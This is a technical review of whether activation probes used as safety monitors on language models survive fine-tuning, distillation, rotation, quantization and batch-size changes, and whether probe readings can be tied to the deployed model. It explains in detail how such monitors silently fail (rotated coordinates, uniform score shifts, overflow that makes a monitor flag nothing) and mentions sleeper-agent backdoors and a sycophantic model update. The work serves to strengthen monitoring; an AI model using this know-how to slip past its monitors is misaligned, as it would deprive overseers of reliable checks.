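# Substrate validity of activation probes: whether a reading taken on one model holds for the system that is deployed

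## What an activation probe reads, and the two questions about deployment

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal signals to estimate whether some property holds. In large language models, the property often bears on safety, such as whether a request asks for something harmful or whether the answer being generated is deceptive. Researchers first used probes mostly to find out what grammatical information a network carries, and some AI companies now run them as monitors on models in public use. Probes add little computation because the model already computes the signals, and they can detect things that never appear in the output.

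Developers build an activation probe on one particular model, but the public often uses a slightly different one, such as a later version, a compressed copy, or the same model with a long set of instructions. The probe may give wrong readings on the deployed model. Even if the readings are accurate, people outside the company may be unable to tell which model they came from.

### Activations and the residual stream

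A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the result as a sum, which in simplified notation is

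h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], with k running from 1 to ℓ.

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector and h(ℓ) is the running sum at layer ℓ, called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, and most probes use activations from the residual stream.

A probe at layer 20 reads the sum of every earlier component's contributions, so a change to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in any of the first 20 layers can change the activation. A change confined to layer 21 and above does not affect it, provided that the current token and all the text before it are the same, since attention lets every earlier token influence the current one.

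### Building a linear probe

Suppose a developer wants to detect harmful requests. The developer collects a few hundred prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and stores one activation per prompt, for instance the activation at layer 20 for the last token. Each prompt is now a vector h with a label. The developer then fits a weight vector w, as long as h, and a single number b, the offset, so that the score

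s = w·h + b

comes out high for the harmful prompts and low for the rest. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. With three coordinates in place of several thousand, take h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.3. The score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.2. Last comes a threshold. If the developer sets it at 1.0, this prompt raises a flag.

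w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies. The usual way to find w is logistic regression, which chooses the w and b that make the labels most probable. A cruder way is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. This can work surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters computed a direction this way from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. That direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour.

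Besides w and b, a working probe specifies which layer and tokens to read and, in some cases, how to rescale the activations. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared eight published probes for lies and deception. All eight are linear, but one reads the last token of a statement, another combines scores from many tokens of a response, and a third appends the question "Did you lie?" and reads the activation at the yes or no that follows. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) also rescales activations before applying w, using statistics of the probed model's activations on the training data. A frozen probe is trained on one model and applied unchanged to another model or version, so its layer, token rule and rescaling stay the same, along with w and b.

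### Measuring a probe

Suppose the probe scores four harmful prompts at 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and five harmless prompts at 1.1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.8.

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. With the threshold at 1.0, recall is 2 out of 4 and the false-positive rate is 1 out of 5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 flags a third harmful prompt without flagging another harmless one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 20% is therefore 75%, because no threshold flags more harmful prompts without also flagging a second harmless one. If the developer tolerates no false positives, the threshold must be above 1.1, and recall drops to 50%.

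The AUC (also written AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The scores above give 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

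Most papers report AUC, which makes a monitor look better than it would in deployment. Real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, and a false-positive rate of 5% means 50,000 false alarms in every million harmless requests, so a monitor usually has to run well below that rate. *Watching the Wrong Thing*, an audit of monitors that read the internals of audio detectors, shows how far the figures can diverge. On one detector, the AUC was 0.987 with clean recordings as the negatives and 0.851 with harmless but perturbed ones. At a fixed 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitor caught about 61% of attacks. AUC also ignores where the scores lie relative to the threshold. Subtracting 1 from all nine scores in the example leaves the AUC at 0.85, but a threshold of 0.5 then catches one harmful prompt instead of three.

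### What can differ between the probed model and the served model

The probed model is the exact model and configuration on which someone trained the probe or took an audit reading. The served model is the one that answers users' requests. They may share a name and still differ in any of these ways:

- Weights. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and can change all of its weights. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Both produce successors of a base model: Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, pairs Llama-3.1-8B, for example, with its developer's chat version and with a reasoning version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.
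- Adapters. A LoRA adapter fine-tunes a model without retraining all of it. It leaves a weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Adapters are small enough for a server to swap them between requests.
- Number format. Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 where training used 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values.
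- Batch size. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers up. Since computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total.
- System prompt. This is the text that an operator places ahead of the user's message.
- Context length. A probe built on single short prompts may have to read tokens that come after a very long conversation.
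- Tools. Search results, files and the output of programs enter the context as more text.

The substrate is the weights, arithmetic and serving setup that produce the activations a probe reads. It includes adapters, number format and batch size, which all affect how a given text turns into activations. A system prompt, a long context or a tool result changes the input text but not the substrate. The deployed system is the served model plus its system prompt, tools, context and surrounding software.

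Even within one laboratory, the same model does not always produce the same activations from the same inputs. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that replaying stored inputs through the same networks did not always reproduce the stored activations within a preset tolerance. With a different implementation of attention, two fresh runs matched each other exactly but did not match the original. The accuracy of the frozen probes moved by at most 2.22 percentage points. Changing the text had a much larger effect. In one test on random networks, frozen probes scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new passages with numbered sentences, and between 11.1% and 12.2% on the same passages without the numbers. Removing the numbers left the weights unchanged, but it also shortened the text and shifted every token's position, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

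The general idea comes from *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), a series of posts by Matt Farr and colleagues of the research group Groundless. They use "substrate" more broadly, for the whole programmable environment in which a system is implemented, from the algorithm down to the hardware. They argue that safety research on model internals relies on two assumptions. The first is that the structures researchers find will stay stable enough for their techniques to keep working, and the second is that those structures support reliable claims about safety. In one hypothetical scenario, a team builds good probes for goals and planning, and then someone wraps the model in software that gives it tools and an external memory. The plans are now partly stored in files outside the model, and the probes detect nothing. Other scenarios in the series, such as AI systems that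 redesign their own architecture, are even more speculative. But it seems hard to dispute the modest version of the argument, which is that a finding about a model's internals holds for whatever the researcher kept fixed while making it, and that researchers rarely write all of that down.

### Transfer and binding

A frozen probe transfers if it keeps its accuracy on a model other than the one it was trained on. ("Substrate validity" means the same thing but is not an established term.) Barez and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that probes transfer. Two checkpoints (saved states of one model at different points in its training) may encode the same information along different directions, in which case a probe trained on one loses accuracy on the other. Experiments are needed to determine how much accuracy it loses and after which kinds of change to the model.

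Binding is the question of what evidence ties a probe reading to one identified model and configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, raise it for safety claims in general. They call a claim "bound" if its identifier, such as a public model name, leads later parties to the same configuration throughout the period and setting in which they rely on the claim. An "unbound" claim may be true of the system that somebody tested, but there is no way to recover which system that was. Their example is GPT-4o, which became markedly sycophantic after an update in April 2025. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout.

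Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how consistently a model name refers to the same configuration. One of OpenAI's interfaces returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never made up more than 18.8% of a name's answers. Four of the six names were dated snapshots, which users generally treat as fixed. OpenAI does not publish precisely what the code depends on, so many of these changes may reflect only a different server or software build that would not affect a probe's reading. Outsiders cannot tell which changes are harmless.

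Transfer and binding can fail separately. Suppose an auditor gets access to a model before its release, a case that Ristea and Mavroudis discuss, and uses a probe trained on that same model. The probe is accurate and the reading is correct. The company then fine-tunes the model once more, quantizes it and releases it under the planned name. The reading describes a model that was never released, and the auditor cannot tell this from the name.

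In the opposite case, the model is known but the probe is stale, meaning that it was frozen and its accuracy has fallen because the model changed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an example in which researchers trained a probe on a base model and kept applying it while they trained the model further with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, even though they knew which checkpoint they were probing at every step. The score of a new probe fitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

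Success on either question makes the other easier. If someone can prove that the served model matches the probed model in every bit and setting, the substrate is the same and only the text can differ. If experiments show that a probe stays valid under every ordinary kind of quantization, an auditor needs to prove only that the served model is some quantized copy of the probed one, not which number format it uses.

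Whether a probe measures its concept, even on its own model, is a separate question, and a high AUC cannot settle it. Klein shows why with simple algebra. Suppose one score is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and a second score adds 0.5 to the first whenever a prompt contains alarming words. On the second score, every harmful prompt gets 1 or 1.5 and every harmless one gets 0 or 0.5, so both scores have an AUC of 1, but the second partly measures vocabulary. Published probes have similar faults. Von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which true answers go together with something that usually accompanies false ones, such as disobeying a formatting instruction, and each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. *Probing Is Not Enough* describes a probe trained to detect whether a model registers that someone is monitoring it. The probe had an AUC of 1.00, which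 fell to 0.50 when a single tag was deleted from the prompt, while deleting a random stretch of the same length barely changed it. Such a probe could pass every test of transfer, because the next model's prompt would contain the tag too.

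## Why a probe's direction has no fixed meaning outside its own model

A linear probe works only while each coordinate of the activation keeps the role it had when the developer fitted the probe. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, without tying roles to particular coordinates, so the same coordinate can have completely different roles in two models with identical outputs.

### Rotating a model without changing its outputs

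An orthogonal matrix R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. An engineer could replace every activation h in the residual stream with Rh, then edit the weights so that each matrix that reads from the stream first undoes R and each matrix that writes to the stream applies R to its output. The attention modules and MLPs would work on the same numbers as before, so the model's outputs would stay the same. However, a frozen probe with direction w would now compute w·Rh instead of w·h.

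Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1) and the probe's direction is w = (1, 0), which gives a score of w·h = 2. If a rotation R turns h a quarter turn anticlockwise, h becomes (−1, 2) and the score becomes −1. Rotating w as well would restore the score to 2, because Rw·Rh = w·h, but the auditor has to know R to do that.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that this works for whole transformers and called the result computational invariance. It depends on the normalization step between modules. RMSNorm, a common choice, divides the activation by its length, up to a constant factor. A rotation leaves the length alone, so rotating before the division gives the same result as rotating after it. With Rᵀ for the reverse rotation, the edits are:

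- The starting vector h(0) of every token becomes Rh(0).
- The input matrix W_in of each attention module and MLP becomes W_in Rᵀ.
- The output matrix W_out of each module becomes R W_out, and any bias vector added after it rotates too.
- The final matrix W_head, which turns the last activation into scores for the next token, becomes W_head Rᵀ.

R has to be the same at every layer, because the residual stream is a sum and its terms need common coordinates.

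Real models complicate this slightly. After RMSNorm, they usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Because the gains differ between coordinates, the engineer must first fold them into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too.

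An RMSNorm model allows far fewer changes of coordinates if its gains are not folded into the weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the coordinates can then generally only be reordered and have their signs flipped. Those changes are still enough to ruin a probe. If the signs flip at random, the cosine between the correctly converted w and a copy that is reordered but not sign-flipped averages zero. The model's behaviour doesn't change. Across seven architectures, relabelling the coordinates moved the output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

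Engineers rotate models in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a quantization method that rotates the activations to remove the extreme values that make 4-bit rounding inaccurate. A company that used it would serve a model with nearly the same outputs as the original but a residual stream in different coordinates. The company could rotate its probes to match, but an outsider who sees only the outputs could not work out which rotation to apply, since every rotated copy gives the same outputs.

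How much an unknown rotation harms a probe depends on how much of the probe's direction w it preserves. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between w and a full set of perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine between w and a random direction is therefore about 1/64, or 0.016. That is an angle of more than 89 degrees, and a probe pointing that far from w is close to guessing.

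Separately trained models seem to differ by roughly a random rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random start. McCann fitted the rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's and measured its distance from no rotation. The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation would give 32.00. But any two sets of vectors have a best-fitting rotation, so the quality of the fit also matters. After rotation, a dictionary of features from one copy reconstructed most of another's activations. Rotation therefore explains much of the difference between these models, but clearly not all of it, because the activations of individual features were only loosely correlated, with averages of 0.25 to 0.44.

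*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give identical output scores, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map plus a shift converts one model's final-layer activations into the other's. Some linear probe on the second model therefore reproduces the first probe's scores exactly, but with different weights. The theorem covers only the final layer, and many probes read middle layers.

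### Models that share an ancestor

Fine-tuning and distillation into an existing base model start from the base model's weights, and therefore from its coordinates. Plain gradient descent also doesn't directly rotate those coordinates, because rotating the whole model leaves the loss (the error that training reduces) unchanged, so the gradient has no component along a pure rotation. This argument is weaker for Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales its steps separately for each coordinate. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that two rotated copies of one transformer diverge from the first step of training with Adam. Adam may also be why trained models have preferred axes, an explanation that *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports. Preferred axes don't help a frozen probe much if their numbering can still differ between models.

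Sweeney tested whether related models keep the same coordinate numbering by matching coordinates whose activations rise and fall together. In several families, between 96.2% and 100% of a successor's coordinates had the same-numbered coordinate in the base model as their best match. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 100% against its actual parent and 0.2% against a model from the previous generation. However, even the best match may not be close, and slight changes across thousands of coordinates can still rotate a direction built from them.

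A direction can turn a long way even within one training run. McCann's distance between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run was 16.81, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated copy, or an angle of roughly 44 degrees. Step 3,000 is very early in training, so an ordinary fine-tune of a finished model might rotate directions much less.

What does a partial rotation cost? Let δ be the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, with length D, and scale w to length 1. Assume that each class forms a round cloud with the same spread σ in every direction. If w points along δ, the average scores of the two classes lie D apart. If the served model has turned δ by an angle θ away from w, they lie

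w·δ = D cos θ

apart. The spread of the scores is still σ, because a round cloud looks equally wide from every side. The separation measured in spreads, usually written d′, therefore falls from D/σ to (D/σ) cos θ. At 30 degrees the probe keeps 0.87 of it.

To turn this into an AUC, Tsatsos uses the standard formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a probe that starts with d′ = 2:

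| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.921 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.914 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.890 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.841 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.760 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 |

Moderate rotations weaken the probe surprisingly little. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the rotation brings a highly variable direction into line with w, the scores spread out and the probe loses more separation than the table suggests. It can also lose less. If fine-tuning adds a new difference between harmful and harmless prompts that is perpendicular to w, the angle between the old δ and the new one grows, but the scores stay the same because a probe does not measure anything perpendicular to its weights. Tsatsos's distilled models kept more of the separation than cos θ predicts.

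### When every score shifts together

The cosine formula concerns only the distance between the classes, but an update can also move both classes in the same direction. If the update adds the same vector c to every activation, every score changes by w·c and the AUC stays the same, as in the earlier example with nine prompts.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed around −1 for harmless prompts and +1 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the probe flags scores above 0. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the false-positive rate is 2.3% and recall is 97.7%. The AUC is Φ(4/√2), or about 0.998. If an update adds 1.5 to every score, the averages become 0.5 and 2.5, and the AUC doesn't change. But the harmless average is now one standard deviation above the threshold, so the probe flags 84% of harmless prompts.

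A shift of −1.5 is worse because it is harder to notice. False alarms nearly disappear, so the monitor seems to have improved, but recall drops to 16% and it misses about five out of six harmful requests.

Tsatsos's results may show an upward shift in probe scores. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%, although the AUC on the same test set changed by at most 0.042.

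A uniform shift is easy to repair. The developer scores some harmless prompts on the served model and moves the threshold until the false-positive rate returns to its earlier value. In the example, the new threshold is 1.5. This requires no harmful examples, but the developer needs access to the served model's activations, and someone has to notice that the model changed.

### What counts as the same model

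Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, concludes from symmetries like these that the identity of a trained model is a convention. Testing behaviour can show that two models are different but not that they are the same, because any test covers finitely many inputs and the models may differ on the next one. Internal structure cannot settle identity either, because the same function can be implemented in many ways, through reordered units and rotated coordinates, and none of these is more truly the original than the others. So anyone who calls two models "the same" has to name an equivalence relation, a rule for which differences count. This also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI systems identifiable and traceable.

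Glukhov discusses three views on which the problem would not matter. One is that two models count as the same for all practical purposes if they behave the same within some tolerance. Glukhov replies that a modified model could pass every test and still misbehave on one particular input, which is a serious worry in high-stakes uses. This seems right, but it is mainly a point about what testers can know. A fixed model with a limited context length accepts finitely many inputs, so whether two such models compute the same function has a definite answer, even if checking every input is impractical. The rotation argument is a better reply for probes, because w could be useless on a second model even if someone proved that it behaves identically to the first on every input.

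Others would define a model's identity by its weights. Glukhov objects that the symmetries leave no privileged set of weights to compare with. This objection works against using structure to decide which *different* weight files count as one model, but not against the strictest rule, which counts two models as the same only if every bit of their weights matches. That rule is well defined, but it also rejects harmless changes.

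The last view identifies a system by the process that produced it, using records of the data, code and training runs, rather than by the resulting object. Glukhov objects that someone must still decide when two runs produce the same system. McCann's nine models illustrate the problem, because they share a recipe but end up with unrelated coordinates. Still, a probe's owner needs to know whether the served model descends from the probed one, and records of the process contain that information. Sweeney's matching results suggest that descent makes a large difference to the coordinates.

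An auditor can meet Glukhov's demand by specifying what must stay the same: the weights, the activations, the probe's scores within some tolerance, the decisions at a given threshold, or only the ranking that AUC measures. In the shift example, the ranking stays the same but the decisions at the given threshold change.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The main opposing idea is that capable models are becoming alike inside. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks with different data, training objectives and even types of input converge on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: a model that must handle many tasks has fewer workable representations available, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions.

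Their claim is about how examples relate to each other. They measure the similarity of two inputs i and j by the inner product h_i·h_j, and ask whether two models produce the same pattern of similarities. A rotation R doesn't change these inner products, since Rh_i·Rh_j = h_i·h_j. So the hypothesis and the rotation argument can both be true.

A simple probe sets w to the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. Its score for a new prompt is the prompt's average inner product with the harmful examples minus its average inner product with the harmless ones, so it depends only on similarities between activations. If the hypothesis held exactly, an auditor could therefore run the same labelled prompts through a second model, subtract the averages again, and get exactly the same scores, even though the original w would fail there. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box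 Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) builds on a related idea and describes each activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples.

The measured agreement between models is far from exact. Huh and colleagues listed each example's nearest neighbours in two models and computed the average overlap. Between language and vision models, the overlap grew with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

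Later papers disagree about what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that even for unrelated representations, some similarity scores rise with a model's width, and the best score over all pairs of layers rises with its depth. When they estimated this effect by shuffling which examples belong together and corrected for it, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which examples are close neighbours survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement about which examples are related also extends to the global scale, but that exact distances converge much less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that about 88% of the links in this global evidence connect nearest neighbours. They also found that correcting the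 best score over many layers can erase a real trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

This dispute matters for probes because the rebuilt probe described above needs the inner products to agree, and shared neighbourhoods don't guarantee that. So far, there is better evidence for shared neighbourhoods than for matching inner products. Safety probes also look for properties such as "this answer of mine is a lie", which is a fact about the model. A common external world gives us much less reason to expect models to represent that property similarly than to expect them to agree on which prompts describe explosives.

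### How far real updates move a probe

In theory, an update can rotate the direction a probe uses by any angle from zero to a right angle, and the size of the update is little guide to the angle. Adding 1.5w/‖w‖², where w is the probe's weight vector, to a bias at the probed layer raises every score by exactly 1.5. If the later layers make little use of that direction, the model's outputs hardly change. Rewriting every layer after the probed one, however, changes no score on the same text. Researchers can find out how far ordinary quantization, fine-tuning and distillation move the directions that probes use only by running frozen probes on the updated models.

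## Experiments with batch size, numerical precision and quantization

A served model can have the same weights as the probed model and still compute slightly different activations, because computers round numbers as they add them. This is about the smallest change that can occur in a frozen probe's inputs. Quantization usually rounds the weights as well and changes the activations much more.

### How batch size changes an activation

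A computer stores most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the answer. If it keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s to each other first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order in which numbers are added depends on how busy a server is. When many requests arrive together, each core of a graphics processor (GPU) can add up the numbers for its own requests. When there are few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and combines the partial totals at the end. The same batch of requests gives the same bits every time, but users don't control how many other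 people are using the server, so to them the results vary unpredictably.

Engineers can fix this by writing GPU code that adds in the same order at every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such code to the serving program SGLang. But Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that this approach slows down the whole workload, even if only a small part of it needs reproducible results.

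The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. The fp32 format uses 32 bits per number and rounds very finely. Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits. The fp16 format uses 10 of them for the digits and can represent values up to 65,504. The bf16 format uses only 7 for the digits but covers the same range as fp32. Each extra digit bit doubles the resolution, so bf16 rounds eight times as coarsely as fp16.

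### Frozen probes under different arithmetic

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how these differences affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and all three number formats. Khatri trained 768 probes at four depths in each model, some linear and some small neural networks. Their task was to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, or spam text messages from ordinary ones. They read activations from either the last prompt token or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Khatri trained each probe at batch size 4 in one format, then applied it unchanged to the other configurations.

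On the prompt, probe accuracy stayed the same in 74% of 1,392 comparisons and never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Khatri also compared a probe's yes-or-no verdicts on the same example under two configurations. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300.

The activations moved more than that might suggest. Changing the batch size in bf16 typically moved an activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. The change was about eight times smaller in fp16, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. On Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the activations slightly further than converting the model from fp32 to bf16. But the movement had no consistent direction, unlike the uniform shift of 1.5 that ruined the threshold in the earlier example. Going from batch size 4 to 16 moved activations about as far as going from 4 to 8, so each batch size acts like a fresh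 draw of random noise.

Verdicts were less stable once the model began to generate text:

| Token that the probe reads | All examples | Examples where both runs generated the same tokens | Examples where the tokens diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

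The figures are the share of verdicts that changed between two runs. An example counts as diverged if the two runs differed at any of the four positions, so many examples in the last column still had identical text at the 5th token. By the 20th token, diverged examples made up about a fifth of the total but produced about 96% of the changed verdicts.

A language model generates text by scoring every token in its vocabulary, and in this experiment it always took the one with the highest score. When the top two scores are almost tied, a rounding error can change which token is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text. Changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token in 2.1% of examples, and by the 20th token the two runs were on different tokens in 25%. With fp32, changing the batch size altered no token that Khatri checked and none of 201,960 verdicts.

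On the prompt, before any text had diverged, the verdicts on the diverged examples changed only 0.11% of the time (first row of the table). This is evidence that these examples aren't simply harder ones on which a probe would waver anyway. The cause of the divergence also made little difference, since between 12.5% and 15.8% of verdicts on diverged examples changed at the 20th token whether Khatri changed the batch size or the format. The arithmetic determines how often the text changes, and the new text then changes some verdicts.

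When the batch size changed in bf16, 2.1% of the model's first tokens changed, but only 0.14% of the probe's classifications of the prompt did. Token choice is more sensitive because the model selects from more than 100,000 tokens, many with similar scores, while the probe separates two classes that usually lie well apart.

### Why accuracy hides changed verdicts

Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 messages twice. In the second run, 14 correct verdicts become wrong and 14 wrong verdicts become correct. Accuracy is the same in both runs, but 28 verdicts have changed.

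In Khatri's results, accuracy at the 20th token changed by 0.31 points on average, while 2.76% of verdicts changed, about nine times the change in accuracy. Almost equal numbers of verdicts changed in each direction (6,671 and 6,813). The AUC changed by at most 0.05 points on a 100-point scale, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate changed by at most 0.34 points.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. A company that monitors millions of conversations gains about as many false alarms as it loses, and its overall error rate stays the same. It matters more to an auditor trying to reproduce a particular flag, because a second run may generate a different answer and the flag may disappear. Khatri suggests feeding the generated text back through the model under fixed settings before probing it. This removes the main source of disagreement, but the auditor must have saved the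 original text.

In this experiment the correct label depended only on the prompt, because what the model writes next does not affect whether a message is spam. Whenever the verdict changed between the two runs, it was therefore wrong in one of them. With a deception probe, which classifies the model's answer, some changes would be correct because the two runs can produce different answers that require different verdicts.

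These results probably understate the problem for safety monitors. Sentiment and spam are easy tasks with well-separated classes, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they run at low false-positive rates on harder examples. Production servers also use batches far larger than 16. Khatri trained each probe only once, so it is unclear how 0.47 points compares with the effect of retraining a probe from a different random start.

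### When the activations overflow

Khatri had to exclude Gemma-3-4B in fp16 entirely because the model produces some activations larger than 65,504, the largest value fp16 can represent. These activations overflowed, and later calculations returned "not a number", a value that marks an invalid result. At the three deeper layers Khatri recorded, every fp16 activation had this value, on every dataset and at every batch size.

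A linear probe's score on such an activation is also "not a number". Under standard floating-point rules, any test of whether that score exceeds a threshold returns false. A monitor that doesn't check for invalid values would therefore flag nothing, just as it would if the traffic were harmless. The model's token scores were invalid too, so an operator would probably notice the garbled output first.

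### How far quantization moves activations

Quantization usually changes the activations much more than batch size does. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and ran the original and the quantized model on the same text. By the last layer, the activations differed by about 15% to 25% of their length, depending on the text. After the final normalization, the average angle between them was 12.5 degrees. Accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points on average.

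The difference would have been much larger if the errors from each layer had simply added up. Chen and colleagues found that each layer's new error tends to point against the error from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. This doesn't happen in networks with random weights, whose relative error was 6.7 times as large. When they removed the cancellation from the middle layers of the trained model, its final error roughly tripled.

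Chen and colleagues measured the 12.5-degree rotation on whole activations. If the difference between the two class averages turned by the same angle, the probe would keep 98% of the separation, by the cosine formula from the previous section, and an AUC of 0.921 would fall only to 0.916. But that difference can be much shorter than an activation, so an error of the same size could turn it much further.

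Quantization also causes more divergence than a batch-size change for probes that read generated text. It changed the most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions, while a batch-size change in Khatri's experiment changed 2.1% of first tokens. The models and texts differed, but a quantized model's wording should diverge from the original's fairly quickly.

Unlike a change of batch size, quantization also moves activations in directions that are similar from prompt to prompt. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to tell whether a model was running at 16, 8 or 4 bits. From the activation at the last prompt token, the classifiers were right almost every time in the early and middle layers and over 80% of the time in the last third. From the generated text, they were right just under 40% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. If a safety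 probe's w overlaps with one of the directions in which quantization moves activations, every score shifts together, as in the earlier threshold example. Izawa and colleagues did not test safety probes, so it isn't known how often this happens.

### Damage to individual features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each ideally standing for one recognizable concept. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) took autoencoders built for two full-precision models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and applied them unchanged to quantized copies of those models. Duan then correlated each feature's values in the original and the copy on the same tokens. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it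 was below 0.5.

The usual check on a quantized model is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts real text, so lower is better. Duan measured it on Gemma in two ways, first with separate blocks of 256 tokens and then with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, which give the model more context:

| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Degraded | Damaged | Perplexity change, short blocks | Perplexity change, long windows |
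|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | +0.8% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | −6.5% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | −3.5% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | not measured |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | not measured |

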